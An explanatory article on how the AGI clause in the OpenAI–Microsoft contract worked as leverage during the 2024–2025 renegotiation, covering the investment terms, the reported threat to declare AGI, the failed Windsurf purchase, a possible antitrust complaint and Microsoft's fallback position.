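# The AGI clause as leverage in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract talks of 2024–2025

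## What the old contract said and why it was reopened

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Microsoft, the software company, was for years its largest investor and main supplier of computing power. From late 2024 to October 2025 the two renegotiated their partnership, because OpenAI wanted to become a more ordinary company and needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft, in turn, wanted to remove a term in their contract that became known as the AGI clause. Under this clause, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that does most paid work better than people do.

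Much of what the public knows about the contract comes from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning their charitable purpose. Microsoft was a co-defendant. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and it made emails, depositions and the 2019 contract public. The workings of the AGI clause are less well documented, and most of the detail about them still comes from journalists citing unnamed people.

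### What Microsoft paid and what it received

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money, but each investor's profit was capped at a fixed amount and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, Quartz (2026) reported from the trial. These amounts are among the best-established facts in this story, since an index of the trial exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, lists a joint stipulation of undisputed facts that covers the Microsoft rounds. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?* that much of the 2023 commitment was cloud computing rather than cash.

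Each investment had its own profit cap, called a "target redemption amount" in the contracts. The figures below come from Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned compilation that cites the judge's order of January 2026.

| Date | Microsoft invested | Profit ceiling | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
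| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

The ceilings add up to $92 billion, a number that recurs throughout the reporting on the dispute. (A further $750 million in late 2024 took Microsoft's total investment to $13.75 billion.) Press accounts have left some doubt about whether the $92 billion limits Microsoft's profits or its share of OpenAI's revenue, but evidence from the trial shows that it limits profits. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gives $92 billion as the expected overall return on the investment, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treats the number the same way.

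The limit also rose by 20 percent a year from 2025. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that this would more than double it in under four years, which is right if the increase applies to the whole $92 billion. Ithildin applies the increase only to the $60 billion from 2023, in which case the total after four years would be nearer $156 billion.

Under a separate revenue share, OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, whether or not it made a profit. OpenAI did not announce a cap on these payments until April 2026. The Information reported that the cap was $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

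Microsoft also got a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, including models and research methods, that ran to 2030. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider under the 2019 deal and had the exclusive right to resell the models through Azure, its cloud service, according to The Next Web. OpenAI kept the right to sell products built on its own technology, though, according to trial coverage by Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The 2023 terms let Microsoft place 20 engineers inside OpenAI. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, said in recorded testimony that Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue over the whole relationship.

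The licence seems to have worked less well in practice than on paper. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations to share what it knew, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information and the Wall Street Journal.

### How the AGI clause worked

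The definition is the only part of the clause that the public can check against the contract. The 36-page agreement of 2019 became a trial exhibit in 2026, and in it the companies defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. The definition works well enough as a statement of purpose, but as a contract term it doesn't specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or who measures.

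According to OpenAI, as quoted by Goldman in May 2024, its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and such a system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Press accounts from the summer of 2025 add that the board had to make the declaration in good faith, and that Microsoft's only remedy, if it disagreed, was to sue. If that is accurate, Microsoft would have had a hard case, because good faith normally concerns what the directors honestly believed, and showing that they were wrong about AGI might not have been enough.

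A declaration would have denied Microsoft the AGI system and presumably whatever OpenAI built after it. GeekWire, in its account of the court filings, says it would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Microsoft would have kept what it already had, since a declaration would not have turned an older model into AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the published wording back to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The published wording also does not appear to affect Microsoft's claim to profits up to the ceiling. The revenue share is less clear, but "other commercial terms" could well include it, at least for sales of the AGI system. In April 2026 the companies explicitly agreed that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress",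 which suggests that a declaration might have affected them under the earlier terms.

In 2023, along with the $10 billion investment, the companies added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". OpenAI would meet it when its board determined that its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its investors, even if they had not yet done so. This time, according to The Decoder, Microsoft had to approve the method OpenAI used to reach that judgement. Passing the test would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. That could mean the end of the licence, or only that Amazon and Google could sell the same models too, which would have been a much smaller loss.

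How high was this bar? The published figures differ by a factor of three:

- The Decoder gives $92 billion, which is Microsoft's entitlement alone as of 2023.
- Documents that OpenAI distributed to investors, which The Information reported in December 2024 and Willison quotes, put the profits owed to its earliest investors, Microsoft included, at about $100 billion.
- David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI needed $275 billion to pay everyone with a claim under the 2023 agreement. Ithildin lists a $150 billion claim for the vehicle that holds employees' interests, which accounts for most of the gap.

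Whichever figure the contract used, the annual increases pushed it up from 2025 onwards.

The contract also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. If so, the rest of the clause was more threatening, because Microsoft could not try to build a substitute during the life of the contract if it lost access to OpenAI's best technology. No document in the public coverage of the trial confirms this restriction, and it is unclear whether it would have still applied after OpenAI declared AGI.

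### One trigger or two

Accounts conflict on how the two tests fitted together. In June 2025, WIRED described two separate triggers, so that the board's declaration of AGI would have had consequences by itself. In July 2025, the journalist Steven Levy described two conditions that OpenAI had to meet together before it could withhold anything. If the triggers were separate, OpenAI's directors could have cut Microsoft off by a vote. If OpenAI had to meet both conditions, Microsoft could have blocked the process by refusing to approve the profit calculation, which would have made the clause a weak threat.

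Publication of the 2019 contract does not settle this, because the term "sufficient AGI" dates from 2023. The trial's evidence on the 2023 terms was mainly the memo to Microsoft's board and the lawyers' descriptions. Molo told the court that the 2023 agreement widened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. That favours Levy's version, because a declaration of AGI could not have ended a licence that already covered AGI. Piedmont Exedra's reporter gave a different account, writing that Microsoft had no stake in post-AGI technology under the initial agreements and gained one only in the 2025 restructuring.

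OpenAI's statements suggest that the triggers were separate. More than a year after the 2023 deal, OpenAI still used the wording that Goldman quoted, under which the board alone decides whether AGI has been reached and AGI then falls outside the licence. When OpenAI (2025) announced the new agreement in October 2025, it listed Microsoft's exclusive rights "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" among the elements it was keeping from the old one.

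Everyone may have been describing part of the same arrangement. If the 2023 terms extended Microsoft's licence past AGI, but only until sufficient AGI, then Molo would be right about access, and Microsoft would have lost only part of its licence after a declaration of AGI by the board alone. Testing this guess would require the 2023 text. On the present evidence, the board could probably have put some of Microsoft's rights at risk by declaring AGI without Microsoft's agreement, but it is uncertain how many.

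### Why Microsoft signed it

OpenAI insisted on the AGI limit when Microsoft first invested, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. It wanted to keep a technology that might change the world out of the hands of a single profit-seeking company. On the day of the announcement, Altman similarly said that AGI's economic benefits should be "widely distributed" (Fortune, 2019).

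Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in a June 2019 email that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training AI models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Bill Gates would have preferred Microsoft to do the work itself. Hood was unimpressed by the cap on profits, noting that it was larger than the value of 90 percent of public companies. She expected the main return to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure anyway.

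These emails, which GeekWire drew from the court record, explain the investment and not the clause, but they make it fairly easy to see why the clause would not have been a sticking point. Microsoft was investing to gain a large cloud customer and catch up with Google, and it would benefit from both long before anyone had to argue about AGI. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and reported in 2018 that he could see no immediate breakthrough in AGI. The Decoder describes the clause as one that "everyone laughed at".

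By 2025, a declaration of AGI would have threatened an existing Microsoft business. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Microsoft had built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models, and Nadella testified that his company had taken on a "massive dependency" on OpenAI. Even without a declaration, Microsoft's licence was due to run out in 2030.

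### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

OpenAI wanted to replace the capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Investors would hold ordinary shares with no cap on their value, and the company could eventually go public.

Microsoft could block OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 records that the first investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution. These needed consent from a majority of the investing partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so its vote alone was decisive. In his deposition, Wetter confirmed that the approval right covered the conversion. He also stressed that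 Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board. All of this comes from sworn testimony or contemporary documents, so Microsoft's main source of leverage is much better documented than OpenAI's.

OpenAI was also short of time. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was leading a financing that depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. Press reports said SoftBank could withhold $10 billion if OpenAI missed that deadline. The court filings, as GeekWire describes them, suggest the financing could not go ahead at all without the restructuring. Microsoft faced no comparable deadline. Without a new agreement, it would keep its revenue share, its claim on profits and its licence, and it was reportedly prepared to let the talks stall.

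So each company wanted changes that only the other could grant. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted approval of the restructuring and a cut in the 20 percent revenue share, while Microsoft wanted IP rights beyond 2030 and the removal of the AGI clause. One compromise under discussion would have kept the clause but replaced AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant threshold that would have made the clause much harder to use.

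The main dates are these:

- **October 2024:** OpenAI raises $6.6 billion from investors, still under the capped-profit structure.
- **27 December 2024:** OpenAI announces that it will unwind that structure. Its internal name for the work is Project Watershed.
- **June and July 2025:** Journalists publish details of the AGI clause, along with reports that OpenAI has considered declaring AGI on the strength of a coding agent.
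- **11 September 2025:** The companies sign a nonbinding memorandum of understanding and give themselves 45 days to agree final terms.
- **28 October 2025:** They announce a definitive agreement, two days after the 45 days run out and about two months before the SoftBank deadline. The restructuring closes the same day. OpenAI can still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel must now verify the declaration.

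## The threat to declare AGI

On 25 June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software largely on its own. The newspaper's unnamed sources also said that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to remove the AGI clause or at least guarantee Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology after AGI.

The Information, a technology news site, separately reported the same day that Microsoft had asked OpenAI to drop the clause and that OpenAI had so far refused. Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters story, adds that months of talks had not produced agreement on the restructuring. It also includes a joint statement in which the companies called themselves "optimistic" about working together "for years to come"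 and did not mention the clause.

Two news organisations reported that Microsoft wanted the clause removed, and the October 2025 agreement makes this credible because it gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI. The evidence for the coding agent story is weaker. It comes from the Journal's sources, and Fortune (2025) later described only a reported worry at Microsoft that OpenAI would use a strong model as the milestone to declare AGI prematurely. People on either side could have had reasons to leak the story, since it put pressure on Microsoft but also made OpenAI look willing to stretch the definition of AGI to win a commercial dispute. "Discussed" could mean anything from a formal proposal to a remark in a meeting. OpenAI's board made no declaration during the talks.

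### OpenAI had considered giving up the clause

Six months earlier, OpenAI had reportedly been considering dropping the clause. The Financial Times broke the story on 6 December 2024, and Reuters' *OpenAI aims to attract more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024) summarised it the same day. OODA Loop's *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* reproduces the opening of the Financial Times article, which explains that the change would let Microsoft keep investing in OpenAI and using all of its technology after AGI.

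OpenAI needed money for computing, on which it expected to spend at least $5.4 billion in 2024 and $37.5 billion a year by 2029, according to documents seen by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?*. Building data centres on the 5-gigawatt scale OpenAI wanted would cost $100 billion or more, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considers changing AGI provision to allow further Microsoft investment*. An investor is unlikely to pay for much of that if achieving AGI would end its access to the technology.

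OpenAI executives had come to see the clause as "a path to a better contract", according to an October 2024 New York Times report quoted in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft's Partnership With OpenAI*. This suggests that they expected to trade it for something, which may explain why OpenAI refused to drop it in June 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI might have traded the clause for more investment from Microsoft. By June 2025, it wanted approval of the restructuring and a smaller revenue share, and it expected the SoftBank-led financing, so it had less reason to give up the clause for Microsoft's money alone.

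This is an inference from three anonymous reports, and OpenAI may have changed its mind. But if OpenAI was willing to sell the clause to Microsoft, it would have had trouble presenting the clause as a safeguard against a single company controlling AGI.

### What Altman and Nadella said in public

The two chief executives had set out very different views of AGI in February 2025, four months before the Journal's story. Altman wrote in his essay *Three Observations* (2025) that systems that "start to point to AGI" were "coming into view". He called AGI a weakly defined term and said OpenAI generally meant a system that could handle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This is a much lower bar than the contract's definition.

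Altman seems to have anticipated that readers would connect his February blog post about progress towards AGI with the Microsoft contract. He added a footnote saying that OpenAI did not intend "to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" in its relationship with Microsoft, and that it expected to remain Microsoft's partner for the long term. He called the footnote silly and said he had included it because journalists might otherwise "try to get clicks".

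In an interview published as *Satya Nadella*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella what Microsoft would do with AI if its revenue from the technology grew tenfold. Nadella replied that economic growth should come first. If AI was going to be like the Industrial Revolution, he wanted to see comparable growth. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said. His own benchmark was a world economy growing at 10 percent a year, which Patel pointed out would mean about $10 trillion of extra output every year.

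Press accounts in June presented the remark as a reply to Altman in the contract dispute. In the transcript it is less pointed, since Nadella said "us" and was talking about the whole industry's enthusiasm. But he was objecting to a company certifying its own success, which is what the AGI clause allowed.

Later in the interview, Patel asked whether AI would ever automate all the mental work that people do on computers. Nadella said he had a problem with the definitions because such work keeps changing. If an AI agent takes over his email, he said, he will have the new job of reviewing its drafts. This is a serious problem for the contract's definition too. If people keep moving on to new kinds of valuable work as AI takes over the old ones, a system could outperform them at most of what they did in 2019 without ever meeting the test.

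Altman and Nadella both had a financial interest in what they said about AGI. Altman was raising money, and the clause became more valuable to OpenAI as AGI came closer, while Nadella would have gained from an AGI threshold that nobody could reach soon. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of what either company privately expected.

### The "Five Levels" paper

In the same week as the Journal's story, WIRED reported that OpenAI had held back a research paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". WIRED had seen a version from September 2024. The paper proposed a scale of increasingly general and capable systems instead of a single definition of AGI, which it treated as too vague and too all-or-nothing. It placed most of OpenAI's models at the time on the lowest level, with some approaching the next.

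WIRED's unnamed sources said the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. One said people at OpenAI had cited the Microsoft partnership as a reason not to publish it. OpenAI denied holding the paper back for that reason. It described the five levels as an early attempt at terminology and said the document was not a scientific research paper.

A scale for rating AI models could make it harder to declare AGI because outsiders could check the declaration against it. The contract defined AGI without an agreed way to measure it, so nobody could easily prove the directors wrong. If OpenAI had published a scale and rated its own models near the bottom, directors who declared AGI a year or so later would have had to explain how the models had reached the top so quickly.

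An earlier version of the scale could have made this awkward. In July 2024, OpenAI's managers presented five levels to staff, The Decoder reported: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and, at the top, systems that can do the work of an entire organisation. They said that OpenAI was about to reach the second level. The Decoder matched the Charter's definition of AGI, which the contract also uses, to the fifth. On that scale, a coding agent is at the third level, two short of AGI.

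A graded scale was not unusual. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared OpenAI's levels to those used for self-driving cars and noted that Google DeepMind researchers had already published their own five-level scheme. Holding the paper back would have given OpenAI little protection, because the July levels were already public and Microsoft's lawyers could have demanded the draft in a lawsuit. But a draft that OpenAI had declined to publish would be easier to disown in court than an official position.

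### What would have happened after a declaration

If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in July 2025 because of a coding agent, Microsoft could have sued only over whether the directors had acted in good faith.

Bad faith is usually hard to prove, but the directors would have struggled to defend this belief. Programming is only one kind of valuable work. Altman's *Three Observations* had also described the software agent that OpenAI hoped to build eventually. It would do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and be "surprisingly bad" at some things. Such a system is not "highly autonomous", and whatever OpenAI had in the summer of 2025 was presumably weaker.

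Microsoft would also have asked for internal messages. If they showed executives discussing a declaration as a way to get a better contract, Microsoft would have had evidence that the directors were not acting on an honest belief about AGI. The more OpenAI's people treated the clause as leverage, the harder it would have been to use in court.

A lawsuit would have been slow. Musk's case against OpenAI took about two years to reach a jury, and on a similar timetable Microsoft's would have gone to trial well after the SoftBank deadline. Until then, OpenAI could have withheld its newest models from Microsoft unless a judge ordered it to keep supplying them.

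The immediate harm to Microsoft would have been small, though. The company would have kept the models it already had, so its Copilot products would have continued to work. The harm would have grown over the following months and years, as OpenAI and its competitors released better models and Microsoft's customers noticed the difference.

Any rights that lasted until sufficient AGI would have been even safer, because Microsoft could have refused to approve the profit calculation. OpenAI could also hardly have passed that test with a coding agent, because it would have had to show that the agent could earn at least $92 billion over time. The whole company's revenue for 2025 was a little over $20 billion.

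The biggest problem for OpenAI was that it would still have needed Microsoft's approval to restructure after declaring AGI, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to refuse. OpenAI would have risked the SoftBank money and the new corporate structure it had started the talks to obtain, in exchange for a disputed right to withhold future models from its largest investor. OpenAI's board seems unlikely to have accepted that exchange while an agreement was still possible.

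The directors may have been another obstacle. OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him then left. Nadella testified that he had vetoed some of the proposed replacements and suggested "mostly general business leaders", as Luciano-Adams reported from the trial. People with that background would probably have hesitated to risk a financing of this size on a contested technical claim, although this is a guess.

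For these reasons, the threat to declare AGI during the talks was not very credible. A threat to declare it if the talks failed was more believable. OpenAI would already have lost the restructuring, so it would have had less to fear from Microsoft's anger. A coding agent in 2025 was a poor basis for a declaration, but OpenAI would have had until 2030 to wait for a better one, perhaps a much more capable system in 2028.

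### Why Microsoft fought the clause anyway

One person familiar with the talks told WIRED that Microsoft did not expect OpenAI to reach AGI by 2030, when its licence was due to expire. Another described the clause as OpenAI's ultimate leverage. Both could be right, because Microsoft could lose access if OpenAI's board declared AGI and the declaration survived a lawsuit, whether or not the system was actually AGI.

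Microsoft's expected loss can be written as a simple product:

*expected loss = chance of a declaration × chance that it stands × value of the lost access*

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose access to OpenAI's future models until 2030 is worth $100 billion to Microsoft, and Microsoft puts the chance of real AGI by then at 1 percent. If only real AGI could trigger the clause, the expected loss would be $1 billion. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the board declares AGI anyway, and a 30 percent chance that the declaration stands. The expected loss is then 0.20 × 0.30 × $100 billion, or $6 billion, even though Microsoft's opinion about AGI hasn't changed.

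A declaration could cost Microsoft money even if a court later overturned it. If Microsoft lost $20 billion of business while it waited for a ruling, failed declarations would add 0.20 × 0.70 × $20 billion, or $2.8 billion, to its expected loss. On these assumptions, Microsoft should have been willing to give up to $8.8 billion in other terms to remove the clause, even if it was quite sure that AGI was far away.

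A 20 percent chance may not be too high, because Microsoft had reason to doubt that OpenAI's board would avoid a declaration just because it would harm OpenAI. The board fired Altman in 2023 without consulting Microsoft, which learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to court filings described by GeekWire. Within days, Microsoft was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff at a cost that Nadella later confirmed as roughly $25 billion. The board had new members by 2025, but it could still make a sudden decision that Microsoft could not block.

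The same calculation helps explain why Microsoft could have accepted several changes to the clause. Replacing AGI with superintelligence would have made a declaration less likely. Giving the decision to someone other than OpenAI's board would have reduced the chance that a premature declaration would stand. A guarantee of access after AGI, which the Journal's sources said Microsoft would accept, would have protected Microsoft more, because it would have lost very little no matter when OpenAI declared AGI.

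## Windsurf, the antitrust threat and Microsoft's readiness to walk away

The AGI clause could hurt Microsoft only in the future, but by the summer of 2025 Microsoft's existing rights were already complicating OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers.

### The exception OpenAI wanted

Windsurf's main product is a code editor that suggests code as the user types and includes an agent that can write and correct longer pieces on its own. In May 2025, the company entered an exclusivity period with OpenAI, which was offering $3 billion to buy it. OpenAI had earlier approached the makers of Cursor, a competing editor, but they did not want to sell, as Garfinkle reported in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (2025).

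Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* reports that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft a claim on all of OpenAI's technology, including anything OpenAI gained through acquisitions, unless the companies negotiated an exception. Axios gives no source for this, but it is consistent with Nadella's sworn testimony in May 2026. He told the jury that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology without operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

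Microsoft owns GitHub, whose coding assistant, Copilot, competes with Windsurf. Without an exception to Microsoft's licence, OpenAI would have paid $3 billion for Windsurf and then had to share the product's technology with a competitor. OpenAI suggested that excluding Windsurf from the licence could spare both companies trouble with regulators, since Microsoft already owned GitHub.

Microsoft had no apparent reason to grant the exception for nothing. If it did, Copilot would face a stronger competitor whose technology Microsoft could not see. If it refused, either OpenAI would buy Windsurf anyway and Microsoft would get access, or the purchase would fail. Microsoft would have preferred either outcome to granting the exception, so OpenAI would probably have had to offer something in return, such as a concession in the wider talks.

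Microsoft apparently made an exception for another acquisition. When OpenAI bought io, the hardware start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, Microsoft agreed to exempt io's technology because it had no plans to make consumer AI devices, according to Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*. Thurrott doesn't give a source. If the report is right, Microsoft was willing to make exceptions where it had no product to protect.

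### How the purchase collapsed

On Friday, 11 July 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the exclusivity period had expired. Google announced the same day that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers. Google would pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology and take no stake in the company, according to a source quoted by Cai, Hu and Lamba in *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*. Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees stayed with the company.

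By Monday, Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, had bought the rest of Windsurf, including its intellectual property, product, brand and staff. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Cognition, confirmed the purchase. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft got Windsurf's technology.

None of the companies publicly blamed Microsoft. That explanation comes from anonymous reporting, and the accounts differ in emphasis:

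- The Information reported that the talks collapsed over OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and that OpenAI could not get an exception, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*.
- Bloomberg reported that Windsurf itself wanted to keep Microsoft away from its intellectual property, as Shibu relates in *Google Swoops in to Make a $2.4 Billion Deal With a Startup* (2025).
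- The Wall Street Journal had reported in June, before the collapse, that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to have the technology and that the two companies were at a standoff over it.

These accounts are compatible, since Windsurf and OpenAI could both have objected to sharing with Microsoft. The Journal reported the dispute almost four weeks before the purchase failed, so nobody invented it afterwards as an excuse.

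Thurrott goes further and writes that Microsoft "refused to authorize the transaction", which is probably too strong. OpenAI did not need permission to buy a company, as the technology commentator M.G. Siegler argued in *An OpenAI Acquisition Turns Into a Google 'Hackqusition'*, but Microsoft would have had rights to what OpenAI bought. According to the 2019 memo, Microsoft's approval right did cover mergers, but none of these accounts mentions Microsoft using it.

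Other factors worked against the purchase. Anthropic limited Windsurf's access to its Claude models after news of OpenAI's offer came out, which made Windsurf's product less attractive to users. Siegler also pointed out that Cursor seemed to be winning the market and that Thrive Capital had invested in both Cursor and OpenAI, and he wondered whether part of OpenAI was content to see the purchase fail. ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster* describes the tension with Microsoft as one reported cause. The IP dispute was probably the main obstacle, but the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI would have completed the purchase without it.

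Nadella's distinction between access and control is accurate but incomplete. Microsoft's access was apparently enough to stop OpenAI from buying Windsurf, and it could have deterred other start-ups that competed with Microsoft. That gave OpenAI another reason to want a new contract. Microsoft gained less than it might seem, because Copilot still had to compete with Windsurf under its new owner, and Google now had some of Windsurf's best people.

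### The antitrust threat

The Journal's story of 16 June also reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed what they saw as a "nuclear option", which was to accuse Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, ask federal regulators to review the contract, and possibly run a public campaign. Siegler quotes the relevant passages in *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War*. The Journal attributed the account to "people familiar with the matter" and did not report that OpenAI had decided to go ahead.

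The Journal's sources apparently did not say which terms OpenAI would attack. Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft* suggests Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through Azure, the most obvious candidate. A customer who wanted OpenAI's models from a large cloud provider had to use Microsoft's, even if Amazon's or Google's was better or cheaper. OpenAI could also have attacked Microsoft's right of first refusal on its computing contracts, which made it harder to use other suppliers. It could have cited the Windsurf dispute as an example of how Microsoft's IP rights affected competition, because Microsoft sold a coding assistant and could see the technology of a competing one.

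The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US antitrust agencies, had already raised similar concerns. In January 2025, its technology staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The study warned that exclusivity terms could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers, and that cloud companies could use what they learned from their partners to build competing products. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and they noted that not every term appeared in every partnership.

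The FTC was also investigating Microsoft itself. Late in 2024 it had sent the company a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025) reported in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* that most of the questions concerned software licensing and about a third concerned AI. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had cut its own AI research after investing in OpenAI, which could have removed a competitor from the market. It was also examining whether the companies had structured the investment as a partnership to avoid a merger review.

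Microsoft had reason to take the threat seriously. It had given up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 amid antitrust scrutiny in the US and Britain, according to Reuters reporting cited in Futurism's *Bad Breakup*. But the FTC might not have learned much from a complaint. For the January study, the agency had ordered both companies to hand over documents, and they had supplied information until September 2024. OpenAI would have helped mainly by cooperating as a witness who could explain how the terms had harmed it.

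The move could easily have backfired on OpenAI, and Axios warned that OpenAI could end up under tighter government oversight. OpenAI had signed the contract and benefited from it for years, and a party to an agreement that restricts competition can be liable for it. The FTC was also not obviously friendly to OpenAI. Andrew Ferguson, who became its chair in 2025, had backed a January filing that supported Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring.

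OpenAI also had little time. Antitrust investigations can take years and often end without a case, so a formal complaint in June could not have produced a ruling before the SoftBank deadline. The complaint could have helped OpenAI only by worrying Microsoft into compromising, and it might instead have made Microsoft less willing to approve anything.

There is no sign that OpenAI filed a complaint. In July, Thurrott wrote that OpenAI was "prepping" one, but the Journal had reported only that executives had discussed it. The FTC's investigation of Microsoft was still open in February 2026. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) refers to complaints from customers and rivals about Microsoft's licensing practices and mentions none from OpenAI. The public campaign clearly did not happen, though OpenAI could have approached the agency privately, since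 the investigation is confidential.

### Microsoft's fallback

On 18 June, two days after the Journal's story, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to stop negotiating if the companies could not agree on important issues such as the size of its stake. People who knew about Microsoft's plans said the company would rely on its existing contract until 2030 unless OpenAI offered something at least as good (Criddle, Kinder and colleagues, 2025, *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks*). One person close to Microsoft said it was "happy with the current contract".

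This table compares what each company would have been left with.

| If the talks failed | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Keeps its licence until 2030, subject to the AGI clause | Has to keep sharing its technology, including that of companies it buys |
| Money | Keeps its revenue share and its capped claim on profits | Could lose $10 billion or more in promised funding |
| Company structure | Needs no change | Keeps the capped-profit structure, which makes it harder to go public |
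| Alternatives | Can sell other companies' models on Azure, such as xAI's Grok | Can rent computing from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google |

OpenAI had more to lose in 2025. If the restructuring failed, it risked losing the SoftBank money, and investors in its last two financing rounds could turn their shares into debt and claim some of their money back. People close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that investors would stay even if the restructuring was late. They may have been right, but they also had good reason to say so, because seeming desperate would have strengthened Microsoft's position.

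Microsoft's fallback had weaknesses too, since the licence would stay valuable only if OpenAI kept building leading models. If OpenAI lost billions in funding, it would have less to spend on computing, and Microsoft would have exclusive rights to models that customers wanted less. A person close to OpenAI argued that Microsoft needed the technology to keep up with Google and Meta. People close to Microsoft suggested that it needed OpenAI less than before. One said OpenAI was "not necessarily the frontrunner anymore". Microsoft had also begun to offer other companies' models.

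Delay put pressure on OpenAI only until the funding deadline. After that, OpenAI would have had less to lose by filing an antitrust complaint or declaring AGI. Microsoft could therefore probably get the best terms by seeming ready to walk away but reaching an agreement before the deadline.

### The size of Microsoft's stake

The companies had to convert Microsoft's capped claim on profits into a percentage of the new corporation. The Journal reported that Microsoft was asking for a larger stake than OpenAI would give, but the published accounts of its story don't include a number. The Financial Times reported that the companies had discussed stakes ranging from 20 to 49 percent over the previous year. On 16 June, The Information reported that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to take about 33 percent and give up its claim on future profits. Its source was a person who had spoken to OpenAI executives,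 according to Axios.

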